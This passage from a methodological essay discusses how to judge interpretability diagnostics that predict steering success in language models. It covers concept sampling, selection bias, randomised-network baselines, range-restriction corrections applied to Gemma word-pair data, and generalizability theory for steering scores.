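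One of several good replies to Clark and Yarkoni is that a fixed set is appropriate when it contains every concept of interest. For example, a company that only wants to steer a model between formal and informal responses can test that one concept thoroughly and doesn't need to sample others.

Experimental design can also remove much of the problem. Raaijmakers and colleagues argue that the right analysis depends on details such as whether the researcher matched the items across conditions. If each noun has a matching verb of the same length and frequency, differences in difficulty partly cancel. Comparing two diagnostics over the same concepts benefits similarly, because an unusually easy concept may make both look better. Billa's finding that A_lin predicts steering better than the target's score in C(d) is therefore less uncertain than the size of either correlation, though the margin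 might still differ for other concepts.

The most fundamental objection draws on Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which scientists propose a theory, derive risky predictions from it and try to refute it, rather than collecting cases and generalizing from them. On this view, the test cases need not be a random sample. Critics of Yarkoni add that treating every condition as random would leave so much uncertainty that researchers could hardly conclude anything.

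This is a good defence of experiments that test a mechanism, such as Billa's account of how steering changes the output. A hand-picked hard case can be more informative there than a random one. It is a weaker defence of Billa's threshold of 0.1, because surviving a test does not show how often the threshold will fail. Someone who applies it to a new concept relies on how often it was right for earlier concepts, which is the kind of generalization from cases that Popper rejected.

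A better statistical model doesn't solve everything either. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* shows how to treat stimuli as random in modern software, assuming that they are a random sample of the stimuli the researcher could have used. The software will also compute intervals for hand-picked stimuli, but those intervals depend on an assumption that the researcher has not met.

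### Choosing the best of several diagnostics

Fisher's interval also assumes that the researcher chose the diagnostic before seeing the results. Researchers often try several diagnostics, layers or cut-offs and report the best result. That result is usually partly due to luck, so the reported correlation is too high on average.

The following table shows the typical best correlation when a researcher tries several diagnostics over the same concepts. The calculation assumes that all the diagnostics have the same true correlation and that their chance errors are independent.

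| Diagnostics tried | 10 concepts, true correlation 0 | 10 concepts, true correlation 0.5 | 24 concepts, true correlation 0 | 24 concepts, true correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

For example, suppose ten diagnostics each have a true correlation of 0.5 and are tested on ten concepts. The standard error on Fisher's scale is 1/√7 = 0.38, and the largest of ten independent chance errors is typically about 1.54 standard errors, or 0.58. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0.55, so the highest-scoring diagnostic typically has z = 1.13, which converts to a correlation of 0.81, even though it is no better than the other nine. Real diagnostics often measure overlapping things, as Braun's do, which makes the inflation smaller than in the table.

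The remedy is to choose the diagnostic on one set of concepts and measure its correlation on another. In the example, the chosen diagnostic's correlation would fall to about 0.5 on a new set. The layer and cut-off also have to be chosen on the first set. Near-duplicates such as hot/cold and warm/cool have to stay in the same set, because otherwise the second set is not really new.

Splitting a small set makes the estimated correlation less precise. With 12 of 24 concepts left for testing, a Pearson correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.83. Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The researcher leaves out one group of related concepts at a time, repeats the whole selection process on the rest, and tests the winner on the group left out. Cross-validation does not correct for bias in how the researcher chose the concepts.

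That choice can be a form of selection. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* discusses this for experiments on spoken words, where researchers pick the items to present from a larger pool. A researcher who drops awkward concepts, such as plant and parity in Billa's set, after seeing their scores can raise the correlation considerably without intending to mislead.

### Why beating zero is a low bar

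Papers on diagnostics commonly report a p-value that tests the correlation against zero. With 24 concepts, a correlation of about 0.40 is enough to be significant at the 5% level. Many properties of a concept are related, including how common its words are and how well the model handles them, so a correlation of exactly zero is rarely plausible. A significant result does not show that the diagnostic is accurate or that it measures what the researcher thinks.

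For example, Billa tested the 130 pooled points by shuffling the steering effects among the layers of each concept 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as the observed 0.78. But shuffling also removes the rise in steering effects with depth, so any measurement that grows towards the end of the network could pass the test. When Billa controlled for depth separately, the pooled Pearson correlation was 0.51, which is weaker but more informative.

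*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more demanding comparison. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain. The standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper deliberately repeats this mistake in BERT, an older language model, after replacing its learned weights with random numbers. Some of the many combinations of layer and direction still correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

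A correction for the number of tests removes that error, but not every false finding is a matter of luck. A probe can succeed on a random network because information in the input words survives a pass through random layers. The paper therefore recommends running the same method on randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

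With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

The paper applied this test to probes for sentiment in BERT, using 1,000 sentences and 100 randomised copies. At every layer, the probes on the trained network did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word before the first layer.

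A third experiment separated the geographical information that a model's layers receive from what they add. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The initial word representations explained about 45% of the variation in location. After passing through randomised layers, they explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones at first, and clearly better by the end of the network. Comparing the trained layers only with guessing would have made all of the model's geographical information seem to come from them.

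The paper tests probes one concept at a time, so applying this idea to a validity coefficient takes an extra step. A researcher could compute the diagnostic in each randomised copy, correlate those scores with the trained model's steering effects, and count how often the result matches the real correlation. This could be a demanding test for Braun's directional agreement, because even random layers produce different activations for different answers, and these differences might be more consistent in direction for some behaviours than for others.

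Logit-lens accuracy would probably pass a comparison with random networks too easily. A network with random weights would almost never rank the correct token first out of 256,000, so nearly every concept would score zero. The paper calls this comparison a low bar and suggests alternatives, including partly trained versions of the model. For Billa's diagnostic, the trained model's ordinary accuracy would be a harder comparison. If ordinary accuracy did as well as the logit lens, the logit lens would still help to choose a layer, but it would not improve the choice of concept.

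## How the spread of the chosen concepts changes the correlation

A validity coefficient also depends on how much the chosen concepts differ on the diagnostic. A set that ranges from very hard concepts to easy ones usually gives a higher correlation than a set of similar concepts, even if the diagnostic predicts each concept equally well in both. Testing more concepts with the same mix makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this effect. Psychometricians have a formula for estimating what a correlation would be with a different spread, but it can be badly wrong on Billa's word pairs.

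### The formula for direct selection

Karl Pearson published the formula in 1903, and psychologists usually call it Case II, following R. L. Thorndike's 1949 numbering. It covers direct selection, in which cases are selected by their scores on the predictor itself, here the diagnostic. It assumes that the criterion follows a straight line as the diagnostic rises and that the scatter around that line is the same at every level of the diagnostic.

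Let b be the slope of the line, s_x the standard deviation of the diagnostic, and s_e the scatter, meaning the standard deviation of the points' vertical distances from the line. The variance of the criterion has one part that follows the line and one part that does not:

s_y² = b²s_x² + s_e²

The squared correlation is the first part's share of the total:

r² = b²s_x² / (b²s_x² + s_e²)

Dividing r² by 1 − r² and taking the square root gives, for a positive slope,

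r / √(1 − r²) = (b / s_e) × s_x

If the target population has the same line and the same scatter, b/s_e stays the same, and the left-hand side changes in proportion to the spread. Let U be the standard deviation in the target population divided by the one in the sample. The correlation in the target population, R, is then

R = Ur / √[1 + (U² − 1)r²]

Suppose a diagnostic has a correlation of 0.90 over concepts with a standard deviation of 0.17, about the spread of A_lin over Billa's 24 Gemma families, and the standard deviation in the target group is only 0.05. For the sample, r/√(1 − r²) is 2.06. Multiplying by 0.05/0.17 gives 0.61, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. With a target standard deviation of 0.10 the correlation would be 0.77, and with 0.02 it would be 0.24. Hunter, Schmidt and Le explain in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods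 and Findings* that the same algebra works in reverse, so 0.52 in the narrow group converts back to 0.90 in the wide one.

The diagnostic is equally accurate in both groups, since the typical error in predicting the effect of steering from the line is s_e in each. But the concepts in the narrow group differ less from one another, so an error of that size is more likely to put two of them in the wrong order.

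Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, illustrated the formula with 5,000 simulated cases from a population with a correlation of 0.60. When they kept only the half with the highest predictor scores, the correlation fell to 0.40, and the formula corrected it to 0.58. When they instead kept the half with the highest criterion scores, the correlation fell to 0.41 and the regression line became flatter than the population's. A researcher who picks concepts because earlier work has steered them successfully is also selecting on the criterion. Correcting for this selection requires the spread of the criterion in the target population, and measuring that spread requires running the resource-intensive steering experiments.

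### Choosing clear successes and clear failures

Researchers who choose concepts by hand can easily end up with too wide a spread, whereas an employer's staff vary less than its applicants. A set with some concepts that obviously work and others that obviously fail makes a clear demonstration, but most of the concepts a user cares about may lie in between. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, call this excess spread "range enhancement".

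Psychologists sometimes widen the spread deliberately by testing only people with very high or very low scores. In a 1900 study, Alfred Binet compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, simulated the effect on the correlation and found that moderate correlations rise the most. By the Case II formula, if the predictor follows a bell curve and the true correlation is 0.50, keeping only the top and bottom quarters raises the measured correlation to 0.62, and keeping only the top and bottom tenths raises it to 0.72. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, concludes that researchers should not generalize such correlations to the population.

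Even one unusual case can greatly change a correlation. Machine translation researchers have long judged automatic quality scores, such as BLEU, by how well they correlate with human ratings across translation systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) warns that a single outlying system can make a score appear to agree strongly with human ratings when it does not.

If the relation is linear, selecting concepts by their predictor values does not bias the slope. Preacher and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the slope when only extreme groups are available. For Billa's Gemma families the slope is 0.29, so a concept whose A_lin is 0.10 higher gains on average 2.9 percentage points more in target probability. But two clusters of extreme concepts cannot show whether the relation is linear. If every tested concept scored either near 0 or above 0.4, the results would fit a sudden jump at 0.05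 and one at 0.3 equally well. This matters because Billa's advice depends on thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1.

Extreme groups are legitimate when the predictor is much easier to measure than the outcome. A researcher can then measure the predictor for many cases and the outcome only for the highest and lowest. This suits diagnostics well. For example, someone could compute A_lin for 200 concepts and steer only 24 of them, taken from the top and bottom quarters. By Preacher and colleagues' power formula, those 24 would be about as likely to reveal a relation as 45 concepts drawn at random. The researcher would also know the spread over all 200 concepts and could use Case II to correct the correlation downward. Preacher and colleagues had not seen any recent extreme-groups study make this correction.

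Dropping the middle concepts after steering them discards information without saving any work. Some concepts will also have extreme scores partly by chance. In a simulation by Preacher and colleagues in which two measurements correlated at 0.90, only 76% of the cases in the top and bottom quarters on the first measurement were there again on the second. A concept with an exceptionally high A_lin on one set of prompts will probably score somewhat lower on another.

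The corrected value also depends heavily on which population supplies the standard deviation. In an invented example by Carretta and Ree, a student surveys 253 employees about their supervisors, keeps the top and bottom fifths on agreeableness, and finds a correlation of 0.53 with the quality of the working relationship. Correcting to the spread in the general population reduces it to 0.27. For the correlation to drop that much, the standard deviation in the extreme groups would have to be about 2.2 times the population's. If the population were the 253 employees and their scores followed a bell curve, that ratio would be about 1.5 and the corrected correlation 0.39.

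### The formula on Billa's word pairs

The scores that Billa published for the 24 Gemma families can be used to test Case II. The table below divides the families by peak A_lin in two ways, first into an upper half (those above 0.1) and a lower half, then into the outer twelve (the six highest and six lowest) and the middle twelve. The predictions start from the Pearson correlation over all 24 families because the formula does not apply to the Spearman correlations that Billa published. Spearman correlations use ranks, which are always evenly spaced within a subset, however close together the scores are.

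| Families | SD of A_lin | Slope | Scatter | Predicted r | Actual r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.166 | 0.29 | 0.039 | – | 0.78 |
| Upper 12 | 0.149 | 0.26 | 0.056 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Lower 12 | 0.031 | 0.23 | 0.006 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Outer 12 | 0.219 | 0.28 | 0.048 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Middle 12 | 0.061 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.42 | 0.77 |

The standard deviation for the upper half is 0.149/0.166 = 0.89 times that of the full set, so the formula predicts only a small drop in the correlation, from 0.78 to 0.74. The actual correlation is 0.58. For the lower half, the standard deviation is less than a fifth of the full set's, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.22. This is too low, by a much larger margin, because the actual correlation is the same as over all 24 families.

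Most of this comes from the floor effect. Steering barely moves the families with the lowest scores, so their points lie close to the line. Among higher-scoring families, those with similar diagnostic scores, such as gender and plant, can respond very differently. The scatter in the upper half is about ten times that in the lower half, which violates the second assumption. Case II uses the scatter over all 24 families, which is too small for the upper half and far too large for the lower half.

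In the upper half, larger scatter accounts for most of the drop from the predicted correlation of 0.74 to 0.58. Using the upper half's own slope instead of the overall slope lowers the prediction only to 0.71. In the middle twelve, the slope of 0.50 depends mostly on one family, phase, and falls to 0.26 without it.

The gap in the upper half, taken alone, could be due to chance, because the 95% interval around 0.58 runs from 0.00 to 0.86 and includes 0.74. The interval for the lower half, 0.37 to 0.93, excludes the predicted 0.22. A tenfold difference in scatter is also far too large to be plausibly due to chance.

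The outer and middle families have nearly equal correlations, at 0.79 and 0.77. If the formula for range enhancement held, the correlation would be much higher in the outer families. Billa's high correlation therefore does not simply result from putting clear successes beside clear failures. The diagnostic is least precise in the upper half, where a user has to decide which concepts to steer. The typical error there is 5.6 percentage points, while the average rise is 8.6. In the lower half the typical error is only 0.6 points, but steering has little effect there anyway.

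Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, show that Case II is exact whenever the ratio of slope to scatter is the same in the sample and the target population, even if neither assumption holds perfectly. In the Gemma data this ratio is roughly 7 for all families, 5 for the upper half and 40 for the lower half. A researcher who had tested only the lower half and corrected its correlation to the full spread would have reported 0.99, although the uncorrected 0.78 was already very close to the correlation across all families.

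Gross and Fleischman found similar problems in real test scores from 913 schoolchildren. They built six data sets, each of which violated at least one assumption, and mimicked admission procedures that did not depend on the predictor alone. When they kept 90% of the children, the corrected correlation was off by at most 14%. When they kept 70%, it was off by as much as 37%. The corrected value was usually closer to the truth than the uncorrected one, but it was nearly always further away in one data set, where the line became steeper and the scatter smaller as scores rose.

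### Filters on something related to the diagnostic

Researchers often choose concepts by a property other than the diagnostic. They may require a one-token answer, which favours common words, or keep only concepts on which the model already does well. In work on refusal, they may keep only internal features that respond strongly to harmful requests. If the property is related to the diagnostic, selecting on it also changes the diagnostic's spread. Psychometricians call this indirect range restriction, and Hunter and colleagues consider it the usual kind.

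The change in spread can be small enough to overlook. Let Z be the property that researchers filter on, ρ its correlation with the diagnostic, and u_Z the factor by which the filter changes its standard deviation. The diagnostic's standard deviation then changes by a factor of

u_X = √(ρ²u_Z² − ρ² + 1)

a formula that appears in *Indirect Selection*, a chapter on these corrections. If a filter halves the spread of word frequency, and frequency correlates at 0.6 with A_lin, the spread of A_lin falls by only 15%. The filter can still distort the validity coefficient considerably, because word frequency may also affect how steering changes a word's probability.

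Pearson's three-variable formula, Case III, takes this into account. With U_Z = 1/u_Z, it is

R = [r + r_ZX r_ZY (U_Z² − 1)] / √{[1 + r_ZX²(U_Z² − 1)] [1 + r_ZY²(U_Z² − 1)]}

where r_ZX and r_ZY are the correlations of the filter variable with the diagnostic and the criterion in the sample. Dunbar and Linn tried it on a population in which the predictor and criterion again correlated at 0.60. They kept the upper half on a third variable, which correlated at 0.90 with the predictor. The correlation fell to 0.41. Case III restored it to 0.59, while Case II, which ignores the third variable, gave 0.54.

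Filtering can also reverse a comparison between two diagnostics. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, one predictor has a true correlation of 0.50 with the criterion and a second has 0.45. Selecting the top 30% on the first predictor lowers the correlations to 0.29 and 0.33, so the better predictor looks worse. The same could happen if researchers used logit-lens accuracy to shortlist concepts and then compared it with another diagnostic on that shortlist.

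A correlation can even change sign. *BenchScope* (2026) compares language models' scores on two tests, MATH (mathematics problems) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning). Across the 188 models with detailed public results, the Spearman correlation is −0.64, with an interval from −0.71 to −0.54. On the full leaderboard the correlation is positive. The paper attributes the reversal largely to model size. Among models of similar size, those that score higher on one test tend to score lower on the other, while across a wide range of sizes larger models do better on both. The interval around −0.64 is narrow, but it applies only to that selection of models. The Case II correction cannot undo such a reversal, because it multiplies the correlation by a positive number.

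Case III can correct for a filter on a third variable, but it needs data that interpretability studies rarely report. For a filter on word frequency, researchers would need the frequency of every tested word, its correlation with both scores, and the spread of frequencies in the target population. Often several filters operate together, and some depend only on which concepts came to mind. Hunter and colleagues note that employment researchers rarely have the data for Case III either, and they propose a method that needs no data on the third variable. One version of that approach, Case IV, assumes that the filter variable has no relation to the criterion once the predictor is held constant. *Revisiting Case IV* points out that nobody can test this assumption without observing the filter variable. For word frequency, it would mean that common and rare words with equal A_lin respond equally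 well to steering, which seems doubtful.

### When a corrected correlation is worth reporting

Employment psychologists disagree about how freely to use these corrections, but a corrected value is most defensible when researchers have chosen concepts by their diagnostic scores and measured the same diagnostic on a defined target population. The relationship should be roughly linear with even scatter, and the spread of scores among the chosen concepts should not differ too much from the spread in the target population. Carretta and Ree add that the target population has to be the group that the conclusions will be about. For example, a law school validating an entrance test should use the spread among its own applicants, not among everyone in the country who takes the test. For a diagnostic, that group is the concepts a user is considering, rather than all the concepts a model might represent.

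Sampling error remains after a correlation is corrected, and correcting upward increases it. In Dunbar and Linn's calculations, converting a correlation to a population with twice the standard deviation increases its standard error by about half. With 100 cases and a corrected correlation of 0.50, a researcher would need about 117 more cases to regain the lost precision. Downward corrections also leave wide intervals. If the 0.90 in the first example came from 24 concepts, its 95% interval would be 0.78 to 0.96. Converting to the narrow group would give an estimate of 0.52, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.69.

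Researchers should therefore report both the corrected and uncorrected correlations, along with the slope, the scatter and the two standard deviations. They should also be willing to correct the correlation down as well as up. *Predictive validities* (2009) criticises reports on a graduate admissions test for consistently favouring corrections that raise the correlation over those that lower it. When the scatter is as uneven as in the Gemma data, the typical error at low and high diagnostic scores is more informative than any single corrected correlation.

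The correlation cannot yet be corrected for safety-critical concepts, because the formula needs the standard deviation of their diagnostic scores. Billa's only safety-related family, danger, has a single score, which is not enough to calculate a standard deviation. The refusal demonstration adds no A_lin scores, because it measures how well each layer separates harmful from harmless prompts. A_lin cannot be applied to deception, so researchers would need the spread of scores on whatever diagnostic replaces it, and that diagnostic's correlation with steering success over ordinary concepts.

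Measuring the spread would take fairly little work, because it requires prompts for a few dozen forms of deception or power-seeking but no steering. If all these concepts scored near zero, as danger does, their standard deviation would be close to zero and the diagnostic could not be used to predict which of them are easier to steer, however high its correlation over colours and continents. If their scores varied, Case II would give a provisional estimate, assuming the line and scatter are the same for deception as for the concepts already tested. Checking that assumption would require steering at least some of the new concepts.

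## Dividing the variance between concepts, prompts and models

Steering scores vary partly because of the prompts and the model that the researchers happened to use. With other prompts, some concepts would have scored higher and others lower. A diagnostic that predicts how well concepts steer in general cannot predict these chance differences, so they limit how high its validity coefficient can be. Researchers can use generalizability theory to estimate how much of the variance comes from concepts, prompts and models, and how much more dependable the scores would become with more prompts or models.

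### Facets and variance components

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Robert Brennan wrote the most extensive later treatment in 2001. Older test theory divides a score into a true score and a single error term. Cronbach and colleagues used the analysis of variance to divide that error by source.

Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains the method with an invented writing test. Every person answers every essay prompt, and every rater marks every answer. The people are the objects of measurement, and the prompts and raters are the facets. For steering, concepts take the place of people and models take the place of raters. The score of concept c on prompt p in model m is then

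X_cpm = μ + ν_c + ν_p + ν_m + ν_cp + ν_cm + ν_pm + ν_cpm

where μ is the overall average and each ν is a deviation from it. The deviations are uncorrelated, so the variance of the scores is the sum of seven variance components:

σ²(X) = σ²_c + σ²_p + σ²_m + σ²_cp + σ²_cm + σ²_pm + σ²_cpm

| Component | Meaning for steering scores | Estimate in Brennan's writing test |
|---|---|---|
| σ²_c | Some concepts steer better than others on average | 0.25 |
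| σ²_p | Some prompts give higher scores for every concept | 0.06 |
| σ²_m | Some models give higher scores for every concept | 0.02 |
| σ²_cp | Concepts rank differently on different prompts | 0.15 |
| σ²_cm | Concepts rank differently in different models | 0.04 |
| σ²_pm | Some prompts work better in some models | 0.00 |
| σ²_cpm | Everything else, including random variation in the model's text | 0.12 |

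This equation applies to a crossed design, in which researchers test every concept on the same prompts. They can do this when the prompts are ordinary requests, such as how to look after a wooden table, and steering is meant to bring the concept into the answer. Billa's prompts are nested within concepts, because "Paris is the capital of" tests only geography. Researchers cannot separate the difficulty of the prompts from their interaction with the concepts in a nested design, so σ²_p and σ²_cp merge into one component.

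Researchers also have to decide whether to treat each facet as random or fixed, as with the words in Clark's argument. A company that steers only one model can treat the model as fixed. If every facet were fixed, researchers would have nothing to generalize over, and the error would be zero by definition.

### The coefficient and the decision study

Suppose researchers average each concept's scores over n_p prompts and n_m models and then compare the concepts. The error variance is

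σ²_δ = σ²_cp/n_p + σ²_cm/n_m + σ²_cpm/(n_p n_m)

Differences in the general difficulty of prompts or models drop out, because they shift every concept equally. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the remaining variance that reflects real differences between concepts:

Eρ² = σ²_c / (σ²_c + σ²_δ)

With three prompts and two raters, the error variance in the writing test is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09, and the coefficient is 0.25/0.34 = 0.74. Someone who wants to know whether a score exceeds a fixed threshold needs a stricter version, the index of dependability, which also counts general difficulty as error and is 0.68 here.

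Treating the three prompts as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88, because the interaction between people and prompts then counts as a real difference. The higher coefficient applies only to those three prompts.

A decision study uses the estimated components to compare designs before anyone collects more data. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) gives an example from a Californian science test with five practical tasks and three raters. The students' ranking depended heavily on the task (a component of 0.493, compared with 0.298 for the students) and not at all on the rater. Ten tasks with one rater would therefore give a coefficient of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for five tasks with three raters, even though each student would receive 10 ratings instead of 15.

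Many steering studies use only one model. *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) calls this "the problem of one". With a single model, researchers cannot separate σ²_cm from σ²_c, so the analysis counts that model's peculiarities as real differences between concepts. In the writing test, a study with three prompts and one rater would give a coefficient of 0.76, while the correct value for generalizing to other raters is 0.66. Repeating the study with another single rater would inflate the result in the same way. To estimate the missing component, researchers have to analyse several raters, or models, together.

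### Steering scores for 100 concepts

In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) published enough detail to estimate how dependable real steering scores are. They trained a small network that takes a description of a concept and moves a model's activations towards that concept in several steps. They used it to steer Gemma-2-2B-IT towards 100 concepts absent from the training data, with ten requests for each. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

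The standard deviation of the 100 concept averages was 0.241. Within a concept, the standard deviation of the scores was typically 0.427. An average over ten prompts still contains a tenth of the within-concept variance, which has to be subtracted:

σ²_c = 0.241² − 0.427²/10 = 0.0581 − 0.0182 = 0.040

The reliability of the averages is therefore 0.040/0.058 = 0.69. A diagnostic that perfectly predicted how well each concept would score over an unlimited number of prompts would typically correlate at only √0.69 = 0.83 with these averages. The same components give the ceiling for other numbers of prompts:

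| Prompts per concept | Reliability | Expected correlation for a perfect diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

These figures are approximate. The 0.427 is an average of standard deviations, and squaring it understates the average variance. The standard deviation of all the individual scores, 0.495, implies a larger within-concept variance of about 0.21, which would lower the reliability for ten prompts to 0.64. Jin and colleagues also scored a larger set of 500 concepts, whose averages had a standard deviation of only 0.221. Combining that figure with the within-concept variance of 0.21 gives a reliability of 0.57 and a ceiling of 0.76. However, if every concept used the same ten requests, some of the within-concept variance would reflect the requests' general difficulty, and the reliability would be somewhat higher.

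The calculation also treats the model and the judge as fixed. If GPT-4o-mini recognizes some concepts more easily than others, the estimate counts this as a real difference between concepts. The scores would probably be a less reliable guide to steering with another model or judge.

Reliability also depends on how much the concepts differ. Jin and colleagues trained another version of the network on 500 concepts instead of 16,000. Its concept averages had a larger standard deviation, 0.364, and by the same calculation their reliability was 0.86. The network trained on 16,000 concepts steered more evenly across concepts, which left smaller differences for a diagnostic to predict. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, found a larger contrast in counts of the brands that chatbots recommend. With five runs per question, the reliability coefficient was 0.96 over 250 distinct questions but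 0.27 over five versions of one question. A diagnostic tested on closely related forms of deception could likewise have a low validity coefficient simply because their steering scores are hard to tell apart.

### Correcting a correlation for measurement error

Psychometricians often estimate what a correlation would be without measurement error. If ρ is that correlation and R_x and R_y are the reliabilities of the diagnostic and the criterion, the expected correlation between the measured scores is

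r = ρ √(R_x R_y)

The correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. For example, suppose a diagnostic correlates at 0.60 with steering scores whose reliability is 0.69. Correcting for error in the steering scores gives 0.60/√0.69 = 0.72. If the diagnostic has a reliability of 0.80, also correcting for its errors raises this to 0.81. A user should rely on the 0.72, because the diagnostic scores they have in practice will contain errors.

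The correction can easily overstate validity, because a reliability estimate that is too low makes the corrected correlation too high. With a reliability of 0.57 instead of 0.69, correcting only for error in the steering scores would give a correlation of 0.79 instead of 0.72. The correction also widens the Fisher interval, since both ends have to be divided by the same number.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the errors in the two scores are unrelated. In Brennan's invented example, ten people each complete six tasks and receive two scores on every task. The two average scores correlate at 0.73, with reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.59. The corrected correlation is 0.73/√(0.64 × 0.59), or about 1.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Because both scores come from the same tasks, their errors correlate at 0.51, which accounts for part of the 0.73 correlation.

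The correction would be risky for Billa's data for the same reason. Both scores come from the same prompts, so the correction would magnify any agreement caused by the sentence templates. Using half the prompts for the diagnostic and the other half for steering would remove much of this shared error.

Multivariate generalizability theory estimates the shared error directly. It analyses the two scores together and divides their covariance, as well as each score's variance, among the same sources. If x is the diagnostic and y is the criterion, the correlation between the concepts' error-free scores is

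ρ_c = σ_xy(c) / √[σ²_x(c) σ²_y(c)]

where (c) marks the part of each variance or covariance that belongs to concepts. In Brennan's example this is 0.319/√(0.368 × 0.369) = 0.87, instead of the impossible 1.18.

With several models, we can also estimate the covariance for the interaction between concepts and models. It is positive if a concept that steers unusually well in one model also has an unusually high diagnostic score there. Word frequency might predict which concepts steer well on average, but not in which models they do so. Measuring inside each model is worth the extra work only if it adds information that such simple predictors lack.

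### Dependable scores can still be poor predictors

A high generalizability coefficient means that a measure would rank concepts in nearly the same order under other conditions, not that it predicts anything. For example, the number of letters in a concept's name is the same for every prompt and model, so it is perfectly dependable, but it is unlikely to predict steering well.

Dependable scores can also contain a consistent bias. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated three language models that used four versions of a marking scheme to grade 120 written requests by learners of English. Kishore made the simulated models give longer answers higher scores. The average over all models and versions of the scheme had a coefficient of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with human ratings, and neither figure revealed the bias. It appeared only when Kishore tested whether the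 difference between the models' and the humans' scores depended on length. A model that judges steering could have a similar bias, and a diagnostic that predicted long answers would then look valid.

Even the multivariate analysis produces only one correlation for the whole population of concepts. It does not estimate how much the relation between diagnostic and criterion differs between types of concept, such as physical properties and emotions, although this difference matters to anyone applying the diagnostic to a new type.

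### Letting the slope vary by type of concept

A multilevel model can estimate how much the relation varies. Let x_cm be the diagnostic score of concept c in model m, y_cm the effect of steering, and t the type of concept. Then

y_cm = (α + a_t + a_m) + (β + b_t + b_m) x_cm + u_c + e_cm

Here β is the average slope, and b_t and b_m are how far the slopes for type t and model m depart from it. The terms α, a_t and a_m are the corresponding values for the intercept. The term u_c is positive for a concept that steers better in every model than its diagnostic score predicts, and e_cm is the remaining error.

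If τ_t is the standard deviation of the slope between types, and SE is the standard error of the average slope, an approximate 95% prediction interval for the slope in a new type is

β ± t* √(SE² + τ_t²)

where t* depends on the number of types tested. Suppose researchers test six types and find an average slope of 0.30, with SE = 0.07 and τ_t = 0.15. For six types, t* is about 2.57. The confidence interval for the average slope runs from 0.12 to 0.48, so the diagnostic clearly works on average. The prediction interval for a seventh type runs from −0.13 to 0.73. For that type, the diagnostic might be very useful, useless or even slightly misleading. If the slope also varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.10, the interval for a new type in a new model would run from about −0.20 to 0.80.

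Testing more concepts of the same six types would reduce SE but not τ_t. Researchers need more types to estimate τ_t well, because variance components based on a handful of conditions are very imprecise. For example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares the safety scores of five models across four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software setups around a model). Its generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88.

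The prediction interval also assumes that the new type comes from the same population as the types already tested. That might be reasonable if the tested types are colours and shapes and the new type is materials, but it is doubtful if the new type is deception. The diagnostic would need the same scale for every type, which rules out replacing logit-lens accuracy with another measure when testing deception.

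### The same concepts on five models

Testing the same 24 concepts on five models gives 120 points, but a concept that is unusual in one model may be unusual in all of them. The multilevel model allows for this by giving all five points for a concept the same u_c.

The rough formula for near-duplicate concepts also applies here. Suppose that a concept's diagnostic scores correlate at 0.8 between models, and so do its steering scores. The 120 points then count as

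120 / (1 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 34

independent concepts. Even an unlimited number of models would raise this only to 24/0.64 = 37.5. Testing 24 further, unrelated concepts in a single model would give 48. Extra models are still necessary for estimating how much the slope varies between models.

Models may also vary less than their number suggests. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variation in error, and combining the models' ratings made them match pupils' learning less closely. Steering does not depend on the same judgments, but models with similar training data could also respond to particular concepts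 in the same unusual ways.

### From language-model ratings to probes

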